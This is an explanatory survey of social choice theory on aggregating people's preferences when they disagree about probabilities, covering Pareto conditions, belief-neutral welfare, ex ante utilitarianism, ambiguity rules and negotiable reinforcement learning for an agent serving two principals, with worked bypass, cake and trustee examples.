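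Their remedy is to apply the Pareto condition only to lotteries, meaning acts whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. Under this *restricted Pareto condition*, if all members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Neither the duel nor X is a lottery, so the condition doesn't apply to them.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that an expected-utility group satisfies this condition if and only if its utilities are a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, but the result about beliefs is more surprising, because a condition that applies only where the members agree on probabilities also constrains the group's beliefs where they disagree.

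The proof assumes that events are finely divisible. A theorem of Lyapunov's then guarantees that for any two events there is a third whose probability is halfway between theirs for every member and for the group, and the same is true of any other weighted average. The argument has four steps:

1. Take an event to which every member gives probability ½. Winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't are both lotteries, and every member is indifferent between them. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability ½.
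2. Suppose rater 1 gives two events, G and H, the same probability of 0.8, and rater 2 gives both 0.2. The group must also give them equal probabilities. If it gave G 0.5 and H 0.6, we could take an event halfway between H and "not G". Rater 1 would give this event (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and rater 2 would give it (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, but the group would give it (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. Step 1 rules this out.
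3. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the list of the members' probabilities. By Lyapunov's theorem it also preserves weighted averages, like the function in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, so it is a weighted sum. The weights add up to 1 because everyone gives a certain event probability 1.
4. The members agree about enough events to construct a lottery with any odds we like. Harsanyi's theorem applies to these lotteries and gives the result for utilities.

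The theorem puts few limits on the weights. Without further conditions they may be negative, and one member may have all the weight, so dictatorship is possible but no longer required. The weights for beliefs also need not match the weights for utilities. The town could take its view of traffic mostly from rater 1 and still count both raters' wishes equally. Gilboa and colleagues find the result encouraging because, if aggregation were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent anyone but its own voters.

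The restricted condition excludes more than spurious agreements, though. In one example, the town must accept one of two gambles on the earlier lottery "mostly quieter", which is worth −1 to rater 1 and makes no difference to rater 2. The T gamble gives an even chance of the lottery if T is true, and the F gamble gives the lottery for certain if F is true. Rater 1 puts the probability of T at 0.8, so she expects to lose 0.4 from the T gamble and 0.2 from the F gamble, and she prefers the F gamble. A town that averages the raters' beliefs puts the probability at 0.5 and expects losses of 0.25 and 0.5. It therefore chooses the T gamble, overruling rater 1 on a matter that affects nobody else.

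### No-betting Pareto

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposed a test that keeps more of the Pareto condition. It compares two trades that are mathematically identical. In one, Alice gives Bob a banana for an apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. An onlooker has no reason to talk Alice out of her taste for apples. But Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and no shared belief would let both expect to gain.

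Some deals between people who disagree are not bets. Agnes has an idea for a start-up that would net $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the probability of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 0.3 but will provide the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes risks nothing, and Barry would expect to gain at any probability above 1/6, so both would still favor the deal if they agreed on any probability above 1/6.

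One option *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if everyone the choice affects prefers the first given her own belief, and there is some single belief under which they would all prefer it. Nobody in the group needs to hold that belief.

X fails the second part because rater 1 gains from it only if T is above 2/3, and rater 2 only if T is below 1/3. For comparison, a new response, Z, recommends that the town build the bypass with a park beside it. The park is worth one extra unit to each rater, whatever happens to traffic. The table gives the raters' expected utilities if they shared a belief, with Y at 0 as before.

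| Shared probability of T | X: rater 1 | X: rater 2 | Z: rater 1 | Z: rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, both raters expect 1.4 from Z. The no-betting test requires only that they could also have agreed while holding the same view of the facts. Z passes because both would expect to gain under any shared belief between 1/3 and 2/3. By Mongin's standard, however, their agreement on Z is as spurious as their agreement on X, because rater 1 still wants a busier town, rater 2 still wants a quieter one, and each still expects to get it.

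We can apply the shared-belief part of the test without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when every weighted average of the affected people's utilities shows a gain in at least one state. For X, the equal-weight average is −0.5 in both states, so X fails this part of the test.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which Ivy picks a state, Max picks a person, and Ivy wins whatever that person gains in that state. A shared belief that benefits everyone is a way for Ivy to randomise over states so that her average winnings are positive whomever Max picks. By the minimax theorem, such a belief exists exactly when Max cannot randomise over people in a way that keeps her average winnings at zero or less in every state. Randomising over people is the same as taking a weighted average of their utilities.

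A further result explains the name of the test. Suppose a bookmaker knows the raters' utilities and sees both of them choose X over Y. He can infer that rater 1 puts T above 2/3 and rater 2 puts it below 1/3. He then sells rater 1 a ticket that pays a dollar if T is true and rater 2 one that pays a dollar if F is true, each for 60 cents. Both expect to profit, and he keeps 20 cents whatever happens. If they had chosen Z over Y, he would have learned only that rater 1 puts T above 1/3 and rater 2 puts it below 2/3, so they could hold the same belief. Gilboa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for exchanges of money.

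So many agreements pass the test that the impossibility returns for a group that wants to rank every pair of acts by expected utility. When a choice affects only one person, her own belief can serve as the "shared" one, so her preference always passes. The group would have to use rater 1's belief for gambles that affect only her and rater 2's belief for gambles that affect only him, which is the conflict behind the two-rater proof. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this by not requiring a complete ranking. They want to judge particular trades, such as those in financial markets, and can leave other choices unranked.

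The result also depends on which states the model includes. Suppose we add a state in which workers digging the bypass find gold and both raters are delighted. Neither rater thinks this will happen, but if both were sure of it they would both favour X, so X now passes. Gilboa and colleagues recognise the problem and ask for care in choosing the states. They still allow beliefs that nobody holds, because when two people disagree, at least one is wrong and both may be.

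In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test that uses only the members' own beliefs. It requires everyone to prefer the option under each member's belief. Z fails this test because rater 2 would expect −0.4 under rater 1's belief of 0.8. By contrast, Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting definition may be too narrow for people who don't think in terms of a single probability.

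### The belief-neutral criterion

The no-betting test can block an endorsement of X, but it can't rank Y above X, because both raters prefer X. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, developed a criterion that can. Their example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90% sure it was natural, and Bob was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each man expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

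The criterion is for a planner who knows that some members' beliefs are distorted, perhaps by overconfidence, but doesn't know whose. She treats every weighted average of the members' beliefs as reasonable and accepts a conclusion only if it holds under every such average. In the simpler version, she also chooses weights for the members' utilities. One option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if its weighted sum of expected utilities is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one.

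In the bypass case, the reasonable beliefs give T a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. With equal weights, X is worth −1 under all of them, so Y is superior to X and the planner rejects what both raters want. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic. Z is worth +1 under all of them, so it is superior to Y. Y is still superior to X with unequal weights, as long as neither rater counts for more than three and a half times as much as the other. With more lopsided weights, the planner can't rank the two. For example, if rater 2 has a fifth of rater 1's weight, X is worth 0.12 when the probability of T is 0.8 and −1.32 when it is 0.2.

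They also give a version without fixed weights. An option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative, which may vary with the belief, would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. If Y is the only alternative, X is not inefficient, because at 0.8 rater 1 would lose by switching to Y. X becomes inefficient if the raters can also pay each other and money is worth the same to both. At 0.8, they could skip the bypass and have rater 2 pay rater 1 half a unit. Rater 1 would then get 0.5 instead of 0.4, and rater 2 would get −0.5 instead of −1.4. Some such payment makes both raters better off at any shared belief, because their expected utilities from X always add up to −1.

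The criterion often cannot rank two options, as Brunnermeier and colleagues show by changing the pillow story. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the filling is poisonous, and that finding poison would be worth $100. The bet then has an expected total value of −$35 by Joe's belief and +$85 by Bob's, so the criterion ranks it neither above nor below leaving the pillow alone. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

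A planner who wants a complete ranking may end up with a dictator again. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) extends the criterion to a planner who ranks every policy and guards against possible distortions in the beliefs she uses. Under one natural Pareto condition, she always adopts a single member's belief rather than an average, which she regards as a statistical artefact less informative than the beliefs that went into it.

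### What counts as a reason

Anyone who calls unanimity spurious assumes that we can tell when two people have the same reasons. Raters 1 and 2 do have the same reason for favouring X if we describe it loosely, since each expects X to produce the kind of town they like. An observer who accepts this description will call their agreement genuine. So it seems the observer has to decide what counts as a reason before calling any agreement spurious.

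Mongin admits that the diagnosis depends on how one describes the reasons, but he replies that the theory of choice settles the matter. Under subjective expected utility, only the probabilities of events and the utilities of outcomes can justify a preference between acts. The loose description "the kind of town they like" fails this standard because it means a busier town for rater 1 and a quieter one for rater 2, and an outcome has to be the same for everyone before the group can assign it a utility. Mongin suspects that other theories would produce similar cases if they treat beliefs and desires as separate reasons for acting, though he doesn't try to prove it.

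This argument answers the objection, but it also discounts agreements that most economists would want to count. When both raters give T a probability of 0.5, they agree on Y, but rater 1 wants to avoid a quieter town and rater 2 a busier one. If an agreement carries no weight when the raters' reasons conflict, this one carries none either, and Harsanyi's theorem relies on agreements like it.

Mongin accepts this consequence. In another version of his bridge story, everybody knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics welcome the end of the old ways but regret the comfort, because the poor will then demand more political influence. The sentimentalists welcome the comfort but regret the loss of the old ways. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets. Mongin denies that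 their agreement binds the observer, even though no facts are in dispute. He notes that economists have generally been unwilling to go this far.

Gilboa and colleagues offer a narrower reason for discounting such agreement, which is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. This seems the better reason for anyone who wants to keep Harsanyi's theorem. The raters make no mistake in wanting different towns, but if one puts the probability of T at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, at least one of them is mistaken about traffic. Their agreement on X is suspect because it would end if they came to share a belief about T, whatever that belief was. This objection does not apply to their agreement on Y when both put the probability of T at 0.5.

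This reason for discounting agreement depends on a view of probability like that of Gilboa and colleagues, who hold that people argue about probabilities and revise them when they get new evidence, even where nobody can measure the true value. A dispute about traffic fits this view, since a good study might lead both raters to revise their estimates. The view lies between two others. If probabilities were as easy to measure as heights, the raters would soon settle their dispute and nobody would need the test. If probabilities were only part of a mathematical description of people's choices, neither rater could be mistaken, and the bet on oil would be no more suspect than the trade in fruit.

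The line between beliefs and tastes is still not sharp. Mongin endorses an objection from John Broome and others that the outcomes in these models are not really final. An outcome such as "a busier town" is itself an uncertain prospect. Rater 1 may value it because she expects it to bring jobs, and rater 2 may dislike it because he expects noise and crime. Their utilities then depend on further beliefs, which may also be wrong. An observer who wants to discount only factual mistakes has to decide how far to look for them within the raters' utilities. He can't use the formal tests to decide this, because they all start from a fixed list of states and outcomes.

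## The case for honouring every unanimous preference

When raters 1 and 2 disagree about traffic, each expects to gain 0.4 from X. If the town turns X down because their reasons conflict, both miss out on something they wanted. Telling them that at least one of them must be wrong about traffic does little good, because each already thinks the other is wrong.

Some economists take this complaint seriously enough to keep the Pareto condition in full. Given the impossibility theorems, they drop the requirement that the group should rank acts as a single expected-utility maximiser would. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences*, calls this the "Pareto approach" and contrasts it with the "Savage approach", which keeps the group's expected utility and weakens the Pareto condition.

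### Letting people judge for themselves

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, sets out the defence with an example in which two partners will share a venture's profits equally. The venture repays ten times the outlay if two independent events both happen and nothing otherwise, so it is worth backing only if the chance of both is above 10%. The first partner gives the first event a probability of 90% and the second event 10%, while the second partner gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and wants to refuse. But a group that averages their probabilities for each event gets 50% for each and 25% for success, so it invests.

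Nehring assumes that the partners know each other's opinions and have nothing left to discuss. So both have heard the case for 25%, and neither accepts it. Anyone who insists on investing has to claim that each partner should believe something he doesn't. Nehring points out that paternalistic arguments usually work this way, overriding people's preferences on the grounds that they formed them badly.

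He describes two replies to the paternalist. The "pluralist" reply is that people can disagree without reasoning badly. The paternalist relies on the *common prior assumption*, that rational people start from the same probabilities and differ later only because they have seen different evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. So if rational people must share a prior, at least one of the partners is not fully rational. A pluralist thinks rational people can start from different probabilities, in which case neither partner needs correcting.

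According to the "liberal" reply, somebody has made a mistake, but people have a right to make mistakes in matters of their own interest. This reply seems the stronger of the two, because it doesn't depend on any theory of probability. But it holds only if the people who bear the consequences of the mistake are the ones who agreed to take the risk. That is true of the partners, and of the raters if nobody else lives in the town.

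Nehring also answers the argument that a group needs reasons for its choices and gets none from members whose reasons conflict. Some writers on democracy hold that a decision is more legitimate if the group can support it with reasons its members have collectively affirmed. That could justify siding with a minority whose case is better supported. But when everyone wants the same thing, nobody is contesting the decision, so the group owes nobody a justification. This answer works for a group deciding for itself, but less well for an outside body deciding whether to pay for a bridge.

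Sprumont gives a different reason to be careful, which is that the probabilities in Savage's theory are weights inferred from choices and may not be opinions about facts. He cites an example that Savage and Aumann discussed, of a man whose wife is gravely ill. The man may think her death very likely and still choose as if it had a low probability, because he would enjoy little without her. A group that corrected his probability would be correcting his feelings. Weights of this kind can't be mistaken, and Sprumont thinks it dangerous to drop the Pareto condition in such cases. He agrees that the condition is problematic when people differ about how likely events are. The bypass raters do differ in this way, so his argument can't defend X, but an observer who saw only their choices would not know that their disagreement was about likelihoods.

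Another argument is practical and does not require people to respect each other's beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as companies or states, who could build one AI system to act for both. If either party finds the system's policy unattractive, they may build separate systems instead. Between states, this could mean an arms race in which neither has enough time to make its system safe. The policy chosen for the shared system would then make no difference, because nobody would build it. This argument applies only where people are free to refuse the shared arrangement.

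### What the group gives up

The simplest way to respect every unanimous preference is to keep Harsanyi's weighted sum and calculate each member's expected utility from that member's own beliefs. This is called *ex ante utilitarianism*. With equal weights, X is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 to the group.

It is much harder to say what this group believes. Take any probability q that gives every state a positive chance, and define the group's utility for outcome x in state s as

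wₛ(x) = [a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x)] / q(s).

If we multiply wₛ(x) by q(s) to calculate an expected utility, q cancels out and we are back at the original sum. The group therefore ranks acts as if it had belief q, and we were free to choose q. Here are three versions of the same group:

| Probability of T | Busier, in T | Quieter, in T | Busier, in F | Quieter, in F | Value of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
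| 0.2 | 2 | −7 | −1.75 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.75 | −7 | 2 | 0.8 |

Each act, not just X, has the same value in every row. In the first row the group thinks a bypass would probably make the town quieter, and in the last it thinks the opposite, but we couldn't work out from any choice the group might make which row describes its beliefs. The mayor can find out from either rater how likely the bypass is to bring traffic, but not from the group.

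Mongin proves that the sum satisfies every version of the Pareto condition if the weights are positive, but he does not find this a satisfying way to avoid the paradox. A Bayesian is supposed to have definite probabilities, and this group has none, so in his view the solution abandons Bayesianism.

Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference aggregation under uncertainty*, trace the conflict to particular axioms of Savage's, including two that normally let us separate a person's beliefs from her tastes. P3 requires that her preference between two outcomes not depend on the state in which they occur. P4 requires that if she would rather bet on one event than another, she would do so whatever the prize. Chambers and Hayashi argue that each of these is incompatible with strong Pareto, so giving up only one would not be enough.

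The bypass group violates P3 because its preferences between towns change with the state. It also violates P4. Suppose the town faces the earlier lottery "mostly busier", which makes rater 2 one unit worse off and doesn't affect rater 1, and the town can insure against it in only one of the two states. Insuring in T leaves an expected loss of 0.8, since rater 2 gives F a probability of 0.8. Insuring in F leaves an expected loss of 0.2, so the group insures in F, as if F were more likely. If the town instead faces "mostly quieter", which hurts only rater 1, the same arithmetic makes the group insure in T.

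A defender of the Pareto condition can say this is right, because the group protects each rater in the state where that rater expects to need protection. It looks incoherent only if we think of the group as one person with one belief about traffic.

### Giving the group a definite belief

Mongin tests whether a group can have a belief of its own if its utilities vary by state. He uses a procedure developed by the economists Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, who ask how a person ranks acts and how she would rank them if she held a different, specified set of probabilities. Suppose that in her actual choices outcomes in T count four times as much as the same outcomes in F, and that they would count twice as much if she thought T and F equally likely. Her tastes explain a factor of two, so her beliefs must explain the remaining factor of two, which means she thinks T twice as likely as F.

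Now require the group to respect unanimity in both kinds of ranking. In the hypothetical ranking everyone has the same probabilities, so Harsanyi's theorem applies and the group's utility must be b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ in every state. In the actual ranking it must be a weighted sum too, with weights a₁ and a₂. For the bypass raters, the two fit together only if

bᵢp₀(s) = aᵢpᵢ(s)

for each rater i and each state s. If rater 1 has any weight, this makes the group's odds on T the same as hers, which are 4 to 1. If rater 2 has any weight, they must be the same as his, which are 1 to 4. So only one of them can count, and the impossibility is back.

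The impossibility returns in a weaker, local form that applies only to states in which the members' tastes differ enough. Mongin imagines two people on holiday. In good weather, one cares whether they climb or canoe and the other cares whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither cares. If we divide good weather into excellent and fair, a group of these two must copy one person's odds of excellent against fair, but the theorem doesn't determine the group's probability of bad weather. In a matching result about values, the group must copy one member's utilities across any set of states where everyone's tastes are constant and their beliefs about those states are independent.

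With three or more people, these results need independence conditions like those in the original theorem, and Mongin shows that a group can easily avoid them. In his example, three people give three states probabilities of (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (½, 0, ½). With suitable utilities, the group can give each state a probability of ⅓ and satisfy Pareto indifference in both rankings without copying anyone. He concludes that only part of the paradox remains under state-dependent utility.

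All of this assumes that the hypothetical question makes sense. Mongin suspects that people may not know what they would prefer if they had somebody else's probabilities. A defender of ex ante utilitarianism could refuse to ask the question, at least if the group only has to make choices, though refusing is harder if the group also has to publish a forecast.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The weighted sum still gives us no way to compare one rater's unit of utility with another's. Sprumont proposes a family of rules that avoid the problem by giving up expected utility for the group. In the simplest one, we set the utility of each rater's worst outcome to zero and rank acts by the product of everyone's expected utilities. Changing one rater's unit multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

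For the bypass raters, we add 2 to all the utilities so that each rater's worst outcome is worth 0. X is then worth 2.4 to each rater, and Y is worth 2. Multiplying the two raters' utilities gives 5.76 for X and 4 for Y, so the group prefers X, as both raters do.

One could instead keep a sum and set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but the ranking may then depend on outcomes that aren't among the options being compared. In Sprumont's example, two patients have different diseases, and the group must choose which disease to develop a good treatment for. If an excellent treatment is possible for both diseases, the two options tie. If researchers learn that an excellent treatment for the second disease is impossible, a good treatment becomes the second patient's best possible outcome, so her utility for it rises from ½ to 1 and the group now prefers to treat her disease. The product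 rule's ranking doesn't change, because the rule sets its scale by each person's worst outcome only.

The product can make the group prefer a coin toss to either of its results, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. The certainty of a busier town scores 3 × 0 = 0 and the certainty of a quieter town scores 0 × 3 = 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Some people will see the coin toss as a fair way to treat two raters who want opposite things.

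### An agent that acts for two principals

The group's state-dependent tastes look less strange if we read them as a plan for what the group will do once it learns the facts. If it learned that T is true, it would give rater 1's utilities a weight of 0.8 and rater 2's a weight of 0.2.

Critch worked this idea out for an agent that makes a series of decisions and learns as it goes. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed it further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tried it in a simulation. The agent acts for people or organisations called its *principals*, who know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and must settle the agent's policy before it starts.

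Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from an even split.

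A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could never follow the colour policy. With equal weights it always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. With unequal weights it still splits the cake unless one person's weight exceeds two thirds, in which case it gives that person everything, whatever the colour. The example illustrates the practical argument for the Pareto condition, because if Alice and Bob could each get something worth 25 by not sharing a robot, they would accept the colour policy but turn down an even split.

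The general result says how the weights must move if the policy is to be Pareto optimal, with no alternative that both principals expect to be better. The proof has four steps:

1. The agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies. Each principal's expected utility from the toss is an average of her expected utilities from the two policies. So if we plot the pairs of expected utilities that the agent can achieve, they form a region without dents.
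2. The pair for a Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this region, and we can draw a straight line through it that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives starting weights w₁ and w₂. The policy maximises the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated with that principal's own beliefs.
3. That sum is also what a single agent would expect if a biased coin had settled its situation for good. With probability w₁ the world works as principal 1 thinks and the agent has principal 1's goals. With probability w₂ both belong to principal 2.
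4. An agent in this position would use its observations to work out how the coin had landed. By Bayes' rule, it would multiply w₁ and w₂ by the probability each principal gave to what it observed, and rescale them to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the principals start with equal weights, and the agent observes something to which principal 1 gave a probability of 0.9 and principal 2 gave 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing by their total of 0.60 gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the agent makes another observation with the same two probabilities, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Principals with the same beliefs give the same probabilities, so their weights never change, and we get Harsanyi's fixed weights.

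Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a small grid world called FrozenLake, where an agent walks towards a goal. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of going astray. The experimenters computed a policy and ran it both with and without slippery ice.

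In the world without slipping, the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move slightly lowered principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's, because principal 2 had given it a probability of only 0.8. After eight successful moves, the ratio of the weights had shifted by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about six, and at the ninth frame the agent turned and went to goal 1. In the slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so his weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

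To see whether the losing principal would be tempted to back out, the experimenters also ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey from each point along the two paths, using the loser's own beliefs. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. Principal 1's collapsed after the first slip. These are only two runs with invented principals, so they illustrate the formula but are weak evidence of how people would react. They do suggest that a losing principal may see no reason to leave until it is too late to get much from the agent.

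### When better predictions buy more influence

This rule is easy to object to, since Bob's wish for cake is no less important because he was wrong about a sensor. We might want an agent to trust the better forecaster about facts, but an agent following this rule also does more of what that forecaster wants. In a long-running system, somebody with inaccurate beliefs could gradually lose all say over what happens to him.

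Desai and colleagues find the result a little counterintuitive too, and explain it as settling a bet. Alice asked for priority if the cake looked red, and gave Bob priority if it looked green. Both thought this a good deal, and neither would have got it without offering something in return. The loser can regret the bet, but he can't say that the agent imposed it on him. Even principal 1's loss of all his weight after one slip fits this account. He was certain that no slip could happen, so by his own beliefs he gave up nothing when he agreed to lose his influence if one did.

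How far this excuses the result depends on what the parties knew. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said that he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation and expects bad outcomes from the process it describes. He compared it with a podcast host and guest agreeing to use recording software that the host knows is bad for privacy, where the guest agrees only because he wrongly assumes it is safe. With an agent that keeps running, the parties make a bet like this at every step, and someone with very inaccurate beliefs keeps losing. Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and getting people to cooperate at all, and doesn't claim to know the right balance. He would like the parties to share information first, since people can bring their beliefs closer together in a way they can't with their preferences.

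NeurIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published the referees' reports. One referee doubted that people would want such a policy, writing that in practice they often prefer a fairer arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The referee also thought principals might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

Principals can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs, as the cake example shows, although another referee hoped they would have reason to be honest because a principal whose model predicts well gains weight. Suppose Alice pretends to think red and green equally likely, while Bob is honest and the starting weights are equal. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight rises to 0.83 and she gets the whole cake, as before. If it sees green, Bob's weight rises only to 0.64, which is less than two thirds, so the robot splits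 the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects only 18, less than the 20 he would get from an even split. So the defence that both sides accepted the bet requires some assurance that they reported their beliefs truthfully.

### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

Mongin makes a more basic objection to honouring every unanimous preference. In his view, the Pareto condition has authority because individuals are sovereign over their values, such as their goals and tastes. They are not sovereign over facts, and a preference between uncertain acts nearly always depends on some factual judgement. He therefore rejects the ex ante condition and, with qualifications, prefers to apply Pareto only to outcomes.

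The liberal reply still holds against this, because people may have no authority over whether a venture will succeed and still have the right to decide whether to put their own money into it. Nehring uses this idea to determine where the Pareto condition applies. He thinks the case for it is strong when the members' own interests are at stake, which he calls *shared self-interest*, and weak when they have *shared responsibility* for a decision.

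Suppose instead that the two partners are trustees who manage a fund for a child. Their probabilities haven't changed, so each still puts the chance of success at 9%. But they no longer have a stake, so their preferences count only as evidence about what would be good for the child. The liberal reply fails, because a trustee has no right to make mistakes with someone else's money. Nehring thinks the pluralist reply fails too, because the 25% is now the group's summary of what its members know, and nobody is telling either trustee to believe it.

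Nehring's standard example of shared responsibility is a court. Three judges must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three would refuse damages. But each point has a two-to-one majority, so a court that votes point by point awards damages. If the judges' job is to answer the three legal questions well, Nehring sees no reason why their agreement on the final result should override those answers.

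He admits the paradox that either trustee acting alone should refuse the investment, while the two together should make it on the same information. The step from "their preferences carry no weight" to "the fund should invest" is the weaker part of his argument, because it depends on how the group combines probabilities. If the trustees take the geometric mean for each event instead of the average, they get 30% for each and 9% for success, and they refuse. Nehring replies with a proof that for some more complicated events, no method that treats members equally and combines each event's probabilities separately can agree with the members whenever they are unanimous. Even so, a child who lost money this way could fairly ask why the fund made an investment that both trustees expected to fail.

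The distinction also matters for the bypass. Two residents who will live with the result have a strong claim to get X if they both want it, but two consultants from another town do not. Someone paid to compare chatbot answers for strangers doesn't seem to have such a claim either. Many real groups fall in between. The residents, for example, are also deciding for their children and for people who will move to the town later. Nehring leaves open how much their agreement should count when self-interest and responsibility are mixed.

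## The case for a group without a single probability

Gilboa and colleagues' restriction gives the town a single probability for T, such as 0.5, that might not match either rater's. Ex ante utilitarianism leaves the town with no identifiable belief. A third approach keeps the raters' disagreement as part of the group's belief. If rater 1 puts T at 0.8 and rater 2 puts it at 0.2, the group can treat every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 as plausible and try to choose without settling on one.

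### Two rules for a range of probabilities

With a range of probabilities, an option has a range of expected utilities. Two rules for comparing such ranges are standard:

- Under the *worst-case rule*, the group ranks options by their lowest expected utility. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its usual form in 1989.
- Under the *unanimous-probability rule*, which comes from the economist Truman Bewley, the group ranks one option above another only if every probability in the range supports that ranking. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

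The rules are easiest to compare when the raters share values. Suppose both value including a claim in a response at +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and value leaving it out at 0. If the claim has probability p, including it has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, this value ranges from −0.6 to +0.6. A group using the worst-case rule compares −0.6 with 0 and rejects the claim. A group using the unanimous-probability rule reaches no verdict, because including the claim is better than leaving it out at some probabilities in the range and worse at others.

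The response could also deny the claim, which would be worth 1 − 2p. The table compares each option with one worth 0:

| Option | At probability 0.2 | At probability 0.8 | Worst-case rule | Unanimous-probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the claim | −0.6 | 0.6 | Reject | No verdict |
| Deny the claim | 0.6 | −0.6 | Reject | No verdict |
| X, with equal weights | −1 | −1 | Reject | Reject |

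The worst-case group rejects both the claim and its denial. No expected-utility maximiser would do this, because at any single probability at least one of the two has an expected utility of 0 or more.

The last row is the bypass case. X is worth −1 at every probability, so the group rejects it under either rule without first settling the dispute about traffic. But both raters still prefer X, so using a range of probabilities has not brought the group into agreement with its members.

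### Why looser standards of rationality are not enough

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) shows that the unanimous-probability rule gives a group more freedom in how it handles uncertainty but still doesn't let it respect every unanimous preference if the members have exact probabilities. The tests from the two-rater proof explain why. In one test, both raters were indifferent between two acts that could hurt only rater 2, so the group must rank each act at least as high as the other under every probability in its range. If rater 2 has any weight, every one of those probabilities must be 0.2. The matching test requires them all to be 0.8 if rater 1 has any weight. They can't be both, so the group's range shrinks to a single point and one rater has no weight.

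The worst-case rule causes trouble even when the members agree completely about the facts. *Representation and Aggregation of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2008) gives an example with two people who consider every probability possible. In a variation with a prize, both raters consider probabilities of T from 0.2 to 0.8 and use the worst-case rule. Rater 1 wins the prize if T is true and rater 2 wins it if F is true. Each values winning at 1 and not winning at 0. The worst case is a probability of T of 0.2 for rater 1 and 0.8 for rater 2, so each values the arrangement at 0.2. Both would rather have a lottery that gives each of them a 30% chance of winning and leaves a 40% chance that nobody wins.

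A group that adds the raters' utilities values the first arrangement at 1 in either state, because one of them always wins, and the lottery at only 0.6. The group therefore prefers the first arrangement, although both raters prefer the lottery. Changing the weights doesn't help as long as both are positive and the group uses the same range of probabilities. A lottery that gives each rater slightly more than a 20% chance of winning will then produce the same conflict.

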